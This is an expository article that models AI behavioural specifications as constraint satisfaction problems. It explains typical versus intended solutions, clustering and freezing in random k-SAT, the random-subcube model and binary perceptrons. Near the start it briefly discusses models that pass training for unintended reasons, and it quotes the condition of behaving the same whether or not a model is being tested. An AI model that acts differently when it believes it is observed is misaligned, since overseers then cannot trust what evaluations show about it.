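# What typical solutions satisfying a loose AI specification look like

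## What it means to draw a solution at random

A behavioural specification is a set of conditions on how an AI system acts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes a constitution. Neither settles everything a model might do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why the company's models fall short of the Model Spec. One is that training can never cover every possible behaviour. Another is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then act differently in situations unlike those it was trained on. Very different ways of behaving can therefore satisfy the same conditions. It is partly a mathematical question what most of them are like and how close one chosen at random would come to what the designers meant, and answering it requires precisely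 defined terms.

A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation it may meet. Suppose a specification has a single condition, that English questions get English answers. The policies "answer in the language of the question" and "always answer in English" both meet it, so both belong to the solution set, which is the set of all policies that meet every condition. The designers presumably had the first in mind, which makes it the intended policy, but the condition doesn't distinguish it from the second. A specification is loose when very many policies meet it, and underdetermined when those policies differ in ways the designers care about.

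Drawing a solution at random also requires a base distribution, which gives the probability of each candidate before anyone applies the specification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Bowls of oatmeal differ in temperature, colour and smell, each with two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl, and a classifier labels each kind tasty or not. There are 256 possible classifiers, and a uniform base distribution gives each a probability of 1/256. If the specification fixes the labels of six kinds, four classifiers satisfy it, each with probability 1/4. One of them is right about both remaining kinds, two are right about one, and one is wrong about both, so on average they label half of the remaining kinds correctly.

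### A thousand situations

With four survivors there is not much for the word "typical" to describe. Take instead a policy that answers yes or no in 1,000 situations, and a specification that fixes the answer in 900 of them, in line with the intended policy. The other 100 answers are free, so the solution set contains $2^{100}$ policies, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Under a uniform draw each open answer matches the intended one with probability 1/2, independently of the rest, and the chance of exactly $k$ matches is

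$$P(k) = \binom{100}{k}\, 2^{-100}.$$

The average is 50 matches and the standard deviation is 5. All but about 3 in 100,000 solutions have between 30 and 70 matches. Full agreement has probability $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, because exactly one policy in the solution set achieves it.

A typical solution is one with the properties that almost all of the solution set has, as measured by the stated base distribution. Here that means agreeing with the designers on about half of the open situations. An atypical solution has properties found in only a vanishingly small share of the set, though there may still be a great many such solutions. In this example, some 19 trillion solutions agree with the intended policy on 90 or more of the open situations, but they make up only about $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$ of the whole. The distinction comes from the physics of constraint problems. In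 *The large deviations of the whitening process in random constraint satisfaction problems*, Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016) separately locate the point at which typical solutions have a certain property and the point at which every solution has it.

The odds of full agreement depend only on the number of open situations. With ten million fixed answers and the same 100 open ones, the odds would still be $2^{-100}$, although the overall score would be much higher. Even in the original case, a typical solution matches the intended policy in about 950 of the 1,000 situations, so an examiner who sampled them evenly would report about 95 per cent agreement. One convenient measure of looseness is the entropy density, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of solutions, divided by the number of variables. Here it is 100/1,000, or 0.1 bits per situation.

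Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, ran a version of this case as a baseline. Their functions give a yes-or-no output for each of 128 inputs. The researchers fixed 64 outputs, which leaves $2^{64}$ functions, and a uniform draw from those predictably did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the uniform assumption as the weak part of all such arguments. They point out that treating every labelling as equally probable in effect assumes that learning is impossible, because no answer then carries information about any other. Philosophers have long disputed whether ignorance ever justifies a uniform distribution.

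### Conditions that tie situations together

Some real conditions work like the 900 fixed answers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists a few hard constraints, such as never assisting in a bioweapons attack, and each one settles the answer in every situation it covers. Anthropic notes that refusing is always compatible with all the hard constraints at once, so a policy of refusing everything is a solution to that part of the document. Anthropic plainly doesn't intend that solution, and it adds that overcautious refusal has serious downsides of its own.

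Other conditions relate answers to each other without fixing any of them. One from the same document is "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed", which requires the answer under test to equal the answer in ordinary use. Suppose the 100 open situations consist of 50 such pairs. The solution set shrinks from $2^{100}$ to $2^{50}$ policies. A uniform draw still agrees with the intended policy on 50 open situations on average, but because the matches come in pairs, the standard deviation rises to about 7 and full agreement becomes a quadrillion times more likely, at $2^{-50}$. If an open situation is instead paired with one of the 900 fixed ones, its answer is fixed too.

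A problem made of conditions like these is a constraint satisfaction problem. Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues define it in *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems* as a set of $N$ variables, each with a finite list of possible values, and $M$ constraints. Each constraint is a function $\psi_a$ of $k$ of the variables that equals 1 for allowed combinations of their values and 0 for forbidden ones. A solution is an assignment of values for which all $M$ functions equal 1. If there are $Z$ solutions, the uniform draw gives each of them probability $1/Z$ and every other assignment probability zero. The constraint density is $M/N$, the number of constraints per variable, and most of the theory concerns how the solution set breaks up as this ratio grows.

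The best-studied family is k-satisfiability, or k-SAT. Its variables are true or false, written 1 or 0. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is $k$ literals joined by "or", and a solution has to make every clause true. Each clause therefore forbids exactly one of the $2^k$ combinations of its variables. Zhan (2026), in *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT*, gives an example with three variables and three clauses:

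$$(\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3) \land (x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3).$$

This can be read as a small specification. A system discovers a fault and may report it to the user ($x_1 = 1$), to the operator ($x_2 = 1$) and to the developer ($x_3 = 1$). The clauses forbid 100, 010 and 001, so the system may never tell exactly one party. The five remaining policies are 000, 110, 101, 011 and 111. No clause concerns the user alone, but if the system doesn't tell the user, it must tell both the operator and the developer or neither of them.

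The five solutions also fall into two groups. Changing a single answer in 111 gives 110, 101 or 011, all of which are solutions. The silent policy, 000, has no such neighbour, because any single report breaks a clause. In *On the Solution-Space Geometry of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Achlioptas and Ricci-Tersenghi define a cluster as a set of solutions connected by single changes, and a variable as frozen in a cluster when it has the same value in every solution there. All three variables are frozen in the cluster that contains only 000, and none is frozen in the other cluster.

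In large problems, a "small" step can change many variables at once. *Frozen variables in random boolean constraint satisfaction problems* (2012) allows this as long as they are a vanishing fraction of the total, and the clustering theorems of Achlioptas and Ricci-Tersenghi still hold under this definition. A related idea is the rearrangement, which *Entropy landscape and non-Gibbs solutions in constraint satisfaction problems* (2008) describes as a path from one solution to another in which a chosen variable has a different value. Semerjian (2007), in *On the freezing of variables in random constraint satisfaction problems*, studies how large these rearrangements must be. Making the silent system tell the user requires changing at least one other answer too, so the smallest rearrangement has size two.

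Drawing uniformly from even this tiny set takes care. Achlioptas and Ricci-Tersenghi describe a procedure that always works. It computes the fraction of solutions in which the first variable is 1, sets that variable to 1 with that probability, simplifies the formula, and goes on to the next variable. Here $x_1$ should be 1 with probability 3/5, and if it is, $x_2$ should be 1 with probability 2/3. Each of the five policies then has probability 1/5. They call the computing step a thought experiment, since in general it requires counting the solutions. The way one searches for a solution affects which solution one gets. For example, a simpler procedure tosses a fair coin for each variable in turn, unless a clause forces its value. It also always ends in a solution, but it yields 000, 101 and 011 with probability 1/4 each and 110 and 111 with probability 1/8 each.

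The following correspondence carries these terms over to AI policies.

| Constraint problem | AI policy |
|---|---|
| Variable | The behaviour in one situation |
| Constraint | One tested condition |
| Solution | A policy that meets every condition |
| Planted solution, chosen first, with the constraints then drawn to fit it | The intended policy |
| Cluster | A family of policies linked by small edits |
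| Frozen variable | A behaviour that no small edit can change |

The word "tested" matters in that table because a condition that nobody checks doesn't rule out any solutions. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those prompts cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model meets. OpenAI similarly says that its own public test prompts offer a "low-resolution view of spec adherence". *SpecEval* also found consistent discrepancies between what developers promise and what their models do. Strictly speaking, then, today's models are not solutions, and they most resemble assignments that violate a small number of constraints.

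### What one might draw

Drawing a solution at random requires a base distribution $P$ over policies. By Bayes' rule, a policy $f$ in the solution set then has probability $P(f)/P(S)$, where $P(S)$ is the chance that a single draw from $P$ meets the specification $S$, and every other policy has probability zero. Guess-and-check, which draws candidates from $P$ until one meets the specification, samples from exactly this distribution and takes $1/P(S)$ draws on average. That average is 8/5 in the three-clause example and $2^{900}$ in the thousand-situation example with uniform answers.

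The simplest way to draw a solution at random is to draw its input-output table, which lists what the policy does in every situation. All the figures so far assume that each table is equally likely to be drawn. Nearly all tables look like strings of coin tosses, with no pattern that would carry over from the answers the specification fixes to those it leaves open.

One can instead draw the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine what it computes. Many settings of the weights give the same table, and some tables have vastly more settings than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew weights for a small network with seven binary inputs, which can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible tables. They estimate that the probabilities of individual tables span about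 39 orders of magnitude, with simple tables the most probable. They extrapolated the full range from a fitted curve, because no feasible sample would include the rarest tables. The probabilities also depend on the distribution from which the weights are drawn. Mingard and colleagues found that a wider spread of weights, in networks of a suitable type, made complicated functions far more common.

Another option is to draw a program at random by feeding coin tosses to a universal computer, so that a program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, argue that this is the more natural choice if one believes that some computer program generated the function. A function then has probability $2^{-K}$, up to a constant factor that depends on the computer, where $K$ is the length of the shortest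 program for it. In the thousand-situation case, suppose all 900 fixed answers are "no". A uniform draw of tables still makes each of the 100 open answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, while a draw of programs will very probably continue with "no", since "always no" has a very short program. That helps if the designers wanted "no" in the open cases, but if they wanted "yes", the draw of programs does worse than the uniform draw.

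Lastly, one can draw solutions by training a model from random weights until it meets the specification, then repeating with new starting weights. Developers sample from this distribution in practice, but it is the only one of the four that nobody can write down in advance.

### Where the analogy is weak

The correspondence in the table is an analogy. Mathematicians have proved theorems about random formulas, but no theorem extends these results to language models. The analogy has three weak points, some more serious than others.

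Constraints from real problems have structure that random ones mostly lack. In *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2016) represented formulas as graphs, linking any two variables that share a clause. Formulas from industrial uses such as hardware verification and planning split into communities, with many links inside each and few between them. Random formulas showed hardly any such structure. The difference matters for solvers, which can handle very large industrial formulas but fail on much smaller random ones. A specification with separate chapters on privacy, weapons and tone probably resembles the industrial kind, although this is a guess by analogy. Results on random formulas can show what a solution set may look like, but they are a poor guide to which kind a particular specification has.

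The most serious problem with the arithmetic above is that it treats a policy as a string of independent bits. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that it trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. Misaligned behaviour then fell to zero in a quite different test, in which the model works on its own with software tools and faces a dilemma itself. If behaviours change together like that, the 900 fixed answers carry information about the 100 open ones, and the figure of 50 matches may be too low or too high, depending on which ones do.

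Finally, training does not draw uniformly. Models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error, and the results need not match those of guess-and-check over weights. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023, preprint) reports that the two agree to a first approximation, both in its own small system and in an earlier comparison across several datasets and network designs. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that they can differ. In matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, guess-and-check generalises better as the model gets deeper but worse as it gets wider, and gradient descent provably generalises better than guess-and-check once the model is wide enough. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and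 Berchenko, 2026) finds that the amount of data also matters. In networks with binary weights, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

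## How the set of solutions changes as constraints are added

Theorists study how a solution set shrinks by adding random constraints. In random k-SAT, each new clause takes $k$ of the $N$ variables at random and negates each with probability 1/2. Adding clauses raises the constraint density $\alpha = M/N$, where $M$ is the number of clauses. In the 2000s, physicists predicted how the solutions would change as the density rises. At first, almost all of them form one connected region, which splits into exponentially many clusters at some density. At a higher density, a few clusters hold almost all the solutions, and eventually no solutions remain. Mathematicians have since proved much of this for large $k$, some of it only in late 2026, but parts still rest on physics calculations.

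### Where the solutions run out

A random clause rules out any given assignment with probability $2^{-k}$, so the average number of solutions is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = 2^N\,(1 - 2^{-k})^{\alpha N}.$$

Each extra clause per variable lowers the entropy density of the average number of solutions by the same amount, which is 0.093 bits for $k = 4$ and much less for larger $k$. The average drops below one near $\alpha = 2^k \ln 2$, and above that density almost every formula has no solution. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (Gamarnik, 2025) explains the $2^k \ln 2$ scale this way. The actual satisfiability threshold is slightly lower, because just below $2^k \ln 2$ a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average up while most formulas have none. For large $k$, *Fast almost-uniform sampling of random k-SAT solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) gives the threshold as $2^k \ln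 2 - (1 + \ln 2)/2$, plus a correction that vanishes as $k$ grows.

Proving that every $k$ has a fixed threshold took more than thirty years. Gamarnik (2026) recounts the history in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. Chvátal and Reed formulated the conjecture and proved it for $k = 2$, where the threshold is 1. Friedgut showed that formulas go abruptly from solvable to unsolvable, but his theorem did not rule out that the density at which this happens drifts as $N$ grows. Ding, Sly and Sun then proved the conjecture for all sufficiently large $k$ and confirmed the value that physicists had predicted. In 2026 Carenini, and shortly afterwards OpenAI, proved it for every $k \geq 3$.

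The exact threshold is harder to determine for small $k$. *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (2026) proves that the threshold never exceeds the physicists' prediction, which is about 4.26678 for 3-SAT. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (2026) identifies the threshold for every $k \geq 3$ as the largest density at which a certain minimum, taken from the physics of disordered magnets, equals zero. This result has been proved to agree with the simpler formula behind the physicists' prediction only for large $k$.

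### From one region to many clusters

Krzakala and colleagues asked what a uniform draw from the solution set looks like at each density. They used the cavity method, which removes a constraint from the problem, works out how the variables around it would then behave, and combines the answers as if the problem had no loops. This involves assumptions that nobody has justified in general, though the method's predictions have a good record. For small $k$ it puts the three transitions at these densities:

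| $k$ | Clustering | Condensation | No solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.93 |
| 5 | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.12 |
| 6 | 36.53 | 43.08 | 43.4 |

In 4-SAT, the first transition comes at density 9.38. It changes how strongly distant parts of a solution depend on each other, but the number of solutions doesn't jump. A formula with 1,000 variables has on average about $2^{127}$ solutions at that density (a typical formula has somewhat fewer), and in the calculations of Krzakala and colleagues the entropy density varies smoothly through the transition.

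Suppose someone draws a solution, hides every variable within $r$ steps of a chosen one, and asks you to guess the chosen variable from the rest. Two variables are one step apart if they share a clause. At low densities, the revealed values help less as $r$ increases, and in the limit you can guess no better than from the formula alone. Above a density called the clustering threshold, they remain useful however large $r$ is. Krzakala and colleagues give a second definition of the threshold, based on the shape of the solution set. Above it, the solutions fall into groups with almost no solutions between them, and no group contains nearly all the solutions. Their calculations from the two definitions give the same threshold.

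The definition refers to typical solutions because some clusters split off at lower densities. At first, these clusters hold only an exponentially small share of the solutions, while nearly all the rest are still in one region. An earlier calculation for 4-SAT, which weighted every cluster equally regardless of size, had put the transition at 8.297 instead of 9.38.

For large $k$ the natural scale for clustering is

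$$\alpha = \frac{2^k}{k}\,(\ln k + \ln\ln k + c),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The leading term is $2^k \ln k / k$, far below the satisfiability threshold at about $2^k \ln 2$. With $k = 100$, for instance, these formulas would put clustering at about a tenth of the density at which solutions run out.

In the mid-2000s, Achlioptas and Ricci-Tersenghi, and concurrently Mézard, Mora and Zecchina, gave the first proofs of clustering. They showed that for every $k \geq 8$ there is a range of densities at which all but an exponentially small share of solutions fall into groups that differ from each other on a fixed fraction of all variables. They did not establish whether the solutions are connected before they split into groups, or the exact density at which they split.

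Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Variable Connectivity in Random k-SAT*, settled most of this for large $k$. They prove that distant variables begin to carry information at $c \approx 0.871$, where Krzakala and colleagues had predicted 1. Below 0.871, an efficient algorithm can turn one randomly drawn solution into another by changing one variable at a time, in a number of steps proportional to $N$, and every assignment along the way is a solution. From $c \approx 0.96$ upwards, the solutions are shattered into regions that each hold an exponentially small share of the total, and any path of single-variable changes between two regions passes through an assignment that violates a fixed fraction of the clauses. It is still unknown what happens to the connected region between 0.871 and 0.96. All these theorems are for "sufficiently large" $k$, with no figure given, so they don't cover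 the values in the table.

### Freezing

A variable can become frozen in a cluster because reversing it in a solution may force other variables to change. If the variable supplies the only true literal in a clause, reversing it makes the clause false unless another variable in the clause changes too. That second variable may supply the only true literal in other clauses, so the changes can spread.

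In a random solution, the average number of clauses that block a given variable is $k\alpha/(2^k - 1)$, which on the scale above is almost exactly $\ln k + \ln\ln k + c$. If the average is $\lambda$, a variable has no blocking clause with probability $e^{-\lambda}$. When $\lambda = \ln k$, this probability is $1/k$, so a clause with $k$ variables contains about one that is free to change. At higher densities, many clauses have no free variable, and repairs get long. This is roughly where the factor $\ln k / k$ comes from.

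Wang and colleagues prove that below $c \approx 1$, one can reverse any variable in a typical solution with a number of changes proportional to $\ln N$, without leaving the solution set. Above that point, most variables belong to a core in which each variable is blocked by a clause containing only core variables. Reversing almost any variable then requires changing a fixed fraction of all the others.

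At densities $c$ between about 0.96 and 1, the solutions have shattered but typical ones have not frozen. One can change any single variable in such a solution by also changing relatively few others, but almost all other solutions cannot be reached through a series of these small changes.

*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) notes that in problems such as random k-SAT a fixed fraction of the variables always appears in no constraint, so every cluster, even a frozen one, contains exponentially many solutions. Almost every variable can be frozen in each typical solution even though hardly any has the same value in all of the formula's solutions. The proof that Gamarnik presents depends on how rare variables with the same value in every solution are. Averaged over densities, their expected number is at most of order $N^{1/k}$, or about 30 in a million for $k = 4$ if one ignores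 the constant factor.

### Most clusters and most solutions

Suppose a solution set has 1,000 clusters of 10 solutions each and 10 clusters of 100,000 each. Most clusters are small, so a cluster picked at random will almost certainly be a small one, but a solution picked at random will almost certainly come from a large cluster, because the large clusters hold a million solutions in total and the small ones hold 10,000.

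The complexity function $\Sigma(s)$ describes this for large problems. It is the logarithm, per variable, of the number of clusters of a given size: there are about $2^{N\Sigma(s)}$ clusters with about $2^{Ns}$ solutions each. Together the clusters of size $s$ therefore hold

$$2^{N[\Sigma(s) + s]}$$

solutions. The most numerous clusters are found at the maximum of $\Sigma(s)$, where its slope is 0. Most solutions are found at the maximum of $\Sigma(s) + s$, where the slope of $\Sigma$ is $-1$. At that point a slight increase in cluster size costs exactly as much in the number of clusters as it gains in solutions per cluster. Both quantities are exponents multiplied by $N$, so in a large problem even a small difference between them means that the most numerous clusters hold a negligible share of the solutions.

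Condensation happens when the clusters that would hold most solutions no longer exist. As density rises, $\Sigma$ at the point of slope $-1$ falls to zero, and beyond that density the formula predicts fewer than one such cluster. Almost all solutions are then in the largest clusters that still exist, and the number of clusters needed to cover, say, 99 per cent of the solutions no longer grows with $N$. Krzakala and colleagues calculate that, for large $k$, condensation happens at a density of $2^k \ln 2 - \tfrac{3}{2}\ln 2$. This is only about 0.19 clauses per variable below the satisfiability threshold, so the condensed stage takes up a tiny part of the range.

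In 3-SAT, clustering and condensation both occur at about 3.86 clauses per variable, so a few large clusters dominate as soon as the solutions split, and there is no stage with many clusters of comparable weight. *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability* (2008) explains that earlier work missed this because it looked only at the maximum of the complexity function. That maximum describes the most numerous clusters, and for those 3-SAT looks like k-SAT with larger k.

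For k-SAT itself, condensation is still a prediction. The firmest proof is for a close relative, random regular NAE-SAT, in which every clause needs at least one true and one false literal and every variable appears equally often. *One-step replica symmetry breaking of random regular NAE-SAT I* (2020) proved condensation for a positive fraction of these formulas. *One-step replica symmetry breaking of random regular NAE-SAT II* (Nam, Sly and Sohn, 2021) extended this to almost all of them, for large $k$ and every density between the condensation threshold and the point where solutions cease to exist.

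In some problems, all clusters of solutions are exactly the same size. Gao and Morrison (2025), in *The satisfiability threshold and solution space of random uniquely extendable constraint satisfaction*, prove this for a wide class of problems with constraints on $k$ values. In each constraint, any $k - 1$ of the values determine the last one, as in a linear equation. Because the clusters are the same size, picking a cluster at random is equivalent to picking a random solution and taking its cluster. In random systems of linear equations, condensation happens at the point where solutions stop existing.

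### The random-subcube model

Mora and Zdeborová (2007), in *Random subcubes as a toy model for constraint satisfaction problems*, devised a model simple enough to work out by hand. Its solution set is the union of $2^{(1-\alpha)N}$ random clusters, drawn directly rather than defined by constraints. In each cluster, every variable is independently frozen at 0 with probability $p/2$, frozen at 1 with probability $p/2$, or free with probability $1 - p$. The cluster consists of all assignments that agree with its frozen values, so a cluster with $F$ free variables contains $2^F$ solutions. The parameter $\alpha$ stands in for the constraint density.

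Take $p = 0.5$, so that on average half the variables in a cluster are free. A given assignment fits a given cluster if each variable is either free or frozen at the right value, which has probability $(3/4)^N$. On average, then, an assignment lies in

$$2^{(1-\alpha)N}\,(3/4)^N = 2^{(0.585 - \alpha)N}$$

clusters. Below $\alpha = \log_2 1.5 = 0.585$ the clusters overlap so heavily that almost every assignment is a solution. (This part is unlike k-SAT, where even a low density of clauses makes solutions exponentially rare.) Above 0.585 almost no assignment is a solution, and nearly every solution belongs to just one cluster. This is the clustering threshold.

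The fraction $s$ of free variables is also the size exponent of a cluster. With $p = 0.5$ it follows the statistics of fair coin tosses, and the complexity function comes out as

$$\Sigma(s) = H(s) - \alpha, \qquad H(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s),$$

wherever this is not negative. $H(s)$ has its maximum of 1 at $s = 1/2$, so most clusters have half their variables free. The slope of $H$ is $\log_2\frac{1-s}{s}$, which equals $-1$ when $s = 2/3$, so most solutions are in clusters with two thirds of their variables free. Since $H(2/3) = 0.918$, there are about $2^{(0.918-\alpha)N}$ of these clusters, and condensation occurs at $\alpha = 0.918$. At $\alpha = 1$ a single cluster is left, and beyond that there are no solutions.

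With $N = 100$ the formulas give:

| Density | Clusters | Clusters that hold most solutions | Free variables in those | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $2^{40}$ | $2^{31.8}$ | 67% | $2^{98.5}$ |
| 0.75 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{16.8}$ | 67% | $2^{83.5}$ |
| 0.90 | $2^{10}$ | $2^{1.8}$ | 67% | $2^{68.5}$ |
| 0.95 | $2^{5}$ | a few | 63% | $2^{63.1}$ |

These leading exponents become exact only as $N$ grows, but at density 0.75 they are easy to compare with the exact probabilities. A random cluster has 50 free variables on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Choosing a random solution instead weights each cluster by $2^F$, which makes each variable twice as likely to be free as frozen. The average is then 67, with a standard deviation of 4.7. Only about one cluster in 300 has 64 or more free variables, but these roughly 110,000 ($2^{16.8}$) clusters, out of 34 million, hold three quarters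 of all solutions.

At density 0.95 the formula for the number of clusters with two thirds of their variables free gives $2^{-3.2}$, or about a tenth of a cluster, so most samples of the model contain none. The largest clusters that do exist have $s = 0.63$, where $H(s) = 0.95$. With $N = 100$ there are 32 clusters. The largest typically has about 60 free variables, a little under the limiting value, and the three largest together hold around nine tenths of the solutions. In much larger problems at this density, which is close to condensation, the solutions are spread over more than "a few" clusters. The distribution of cluster weights that Mora and Zdeborová derive implies that the ten largest would typically hold somewhat more than half of the solutions, and that covering nine tenths would take hundreds. But that number no longer grows with $N$, while the total number of clusters grows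 exponentially.

Mora and Zdeborová note that, unlike in the model, real clusters need not contain every combination of values of their free variables, the free variables can depend on each other in complicated ways, and clusters can form without any frozen variables. Close to the satisfiability threshold, though, the model with $p = 1 - 2^{-(k+1)}$ matches the physics calculations for k-SAT as $k$ grows, including both the condensation and satisfiability thresholds given above. Almost all variables are frozen in that regime. For $k = 10$, before condensation, only about one variable in 2,000 is free in the most numerous clusters, and about one in 1,000 in the clusters that hold most solutions.

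### What two independent draws have in common

If two solutions of the subcube model are drawn independently and uniformly at density 0.75 with $N = 100$, the chance that they come from the same cluster is below 1 in 500. Different clusters have unrelated frozen values, so the two solutions agree on each variable with probability 1/2, and on about 50 variables, give or take 5, just as two strings of coin tosses would. About a third of the variables in each solution are frozen, but comparing the two solutions does not reveal this.

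At density 0.95, if the solutions come from different clusters, they again agree on about half the variables. If they come from the same cluster, they agree on all of the frozen 37 per cent and half of the free 63 per cent, which makes about 68 per cent in a large problem. The probability that they come from the same cluster varies from one sample of the model to another, and averages roughly a quarter in the limit of large $N$.

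The problems that the subcube model imitates behave similarly. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) reports that in random graph colouring with $q$ colours, two random solutions below condensation agree on a fraction $1/q$ of the vertices, exactly as if the graph had no edges. *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2018) proves for random NAE-SAT that the values of two randomly chosen variables are almost independent up to condensation. Nam and colleagues find that after condensation, NAE-SAT has the same two outcomes as the subcube model. Reversing every variable in a NAE-SAT solution gives another solution, so they ignore the sign of the overlap, which is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by $N$. After condensation, its absolute value is almost always close to either 0 or one fixed positive number,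 and each case has a probability that does not vanish.

In k-SAT, the variables behave like biased coins. A variable that mostly appears without a negation is true in more than half of the solutions, so two randomly drawn solutions agree slightly more often than fair coins would. According to Krzakala and colleagues, any further connection between a few randomly chosen variables disappears below condensation. *Counting random k-SAT near the satisfiability threshold* (2024) proves this for pairs of variables at lower densities, but it is still a conjecture for the rest of the range up to condensation.

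Below the condensation threshold, examining pairs of variables or pairs of solutions does not show that the solution set has split, but a variable's value can still depend strongly on the values of all distant variables taken together.

### Equal numbers, different solution sets

By analogy with these results, the size of a solution set, the obvious measure of how loose a specification is, doesn't show how varied the permitted policies are or whether small edits can turn one into another. The designers of an AI system would want to know both.

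Two hypothetical specifications for a policy with 100 yes-or-no answers are about equally loose if looseness is measured only by the number of policies that meet them. The first fixes 16 answers and leaves the other 84 open, so $2^{84}$ policies meet it. The second has the solution set of the subcube model at density 0.75, which contains about $2^{83.5}$ policies.

Under the first specification, two random policies agree on 58 answers on average. Any open answer can change by itself, and at most 84 single edits lead from any permitted policy to any other. Under the second, two random policies agree on about 50 answers, and a typical policy has about 33 answers that cannot change while the policy stays in its cluster. Someone who looked at each answer separately, over a large sample, would miss this and conclude that the specification constrains nothing, because no answer is the same in all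 permitted policies. Some clusters overlap at this density, so permitted edits may lead from one cluster to another, but only about 1 in 90,000 of a cluster's policies also belongs to another cluster. Someone making permitted edits at random would almost never reach one of these shared policies.

Developers often correct a model one complaint at a time. If the permitted policies were arranged like k-SAT solutions in the narrow range that Wang and colleagues found between shattering and freezing, every such correction could succeed with a few accompanying changes, but the system would have to break a large number of conditions to reach almost all the other permitted policies. The developers might reasonably but wrongly conclude from their successful corrections that they could steer the system anywhere. Nobody has shown that the policies permitted by a real specification are arranged in this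 way.

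## Typical solutions and the ones that algorithms find

Theorems about typical solutions describe solutions drawn uniformly at random, but people who need a solution rarely get one that way. A search algorithm builds an assignment step by step and stops once every constraint holds. It may repeatedly find solutions in a part of the solution set that a uniform draw would almost never reach. Mathematicians have proved that this happens in the binary perceptron, a very small model of a neural network.

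### The binary perceptron

A perceptron has a single layer of weights. It multiplies each of $N$ input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is high enough and no otherwise. In the binary version every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, so there are $2^N$ candidates. A solution is a set of weights that gives the prescribed answer to each of $M$ random input patterns. Reversing the signs in a pattern turns a prescribed "no" into a "yes", so one can take all the prescribed answers to be yes. The constraints are then

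$$\frac{g_a \cdot w}{\sqrt{N}} \ge \kappa \qquad (a = 1, \dots, M),$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $g_a$ is pattern number $a$, and $\kappa$ is a chosen margin. If the patterns also consist of $+1$ and $-1$ and the margin is zero, the weights have to agree with every pattern in at least half of the $N$ positions. Read as a specification, each pattern is a tested situation, and the weights also determine the answers in all the situations that nobody tested.

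With a margin of zero, each pattern rules out half of the candidates, so the average number of solutions at constraint density $\alpha$ is $2^{(1-\alpha)N}$. Solutions run out at about $\alpha = 0.833$, although this average stays above one until $\alpha = 1$. As in k-SAT, a few unusual instances inflate the average. The physicists Krauth and Mézard calculated the 0.833 threshold in 1989. According to *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, a proof took more than three decades.

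*Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) introduced a version that is easier to analyse. It requires each sum to be close to zero, with $|g_a \cdot w| \le \kappa\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 weights, $\kappa = 1$ and patterns of $\pm 1$, the weights must match each pattern in between 4,950 and 5,050 positions. Flipping the sign of every weight in a solution gives another solution, and because of this symmetry the average number of solutions reliably indicates whether any exist. For $\kappa = 1$, solutions exist up to a density of about 1.82, the density at which the average falls below one.

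### Why almost every solution is isolated

Reversing one variable in k-SAT affects only the few clauses that contain it, but reversing one weight in the perceptron changes every sum. With 1,000,001 weights, 100,000 patterns of $\pm 1$ and a margin of zero, every sum under a solution is a positive odd number. Most are in the hundreds or low thousands, but some are exactly 1. If the sums behave like totals of coin tosses that happened to come out positive, about 160 of them equal 1. Reversing a weight moves each sum up or down by 2, so each of these 160 has a chance of about one half of becoming negative and breaking its constraint. The chance that none of them does is around $2^{-160}$, and the chance that at least one of the million possible reversals leads to another solution is below $10^{-42}$.

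Reversing $k$ weights moves each sum by about $\sqrt{k}$, which could break a fraction of about $\sqrt{k/N}$ of the constraints. The chance of breaking none is about $e^{-c\sqrt{Nk}}$ for some constant $c$. When $k$ is a small enough fraction of $N$, there are too few ways to choose the $k$ weights for any of them to be likely to break no constraints. The nearest other solution therefore differs in a fixed fraction of the weights.

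This estimate is easy to make rigorous for a planted solution but harder to carry over to a random solution of an ordinary instance. In the symmetric version, the transfer works because the number of solutions stays close enough to its average. In *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, Perkins and Xu (2021) used this transfer to give the first proof of isolation. They relied on an assumption about a certain function, which later work verified. The proof shows that typical clusters contain just one solution, contrary to the expectation in the 2019 paper on the symmetric version that they contain many.

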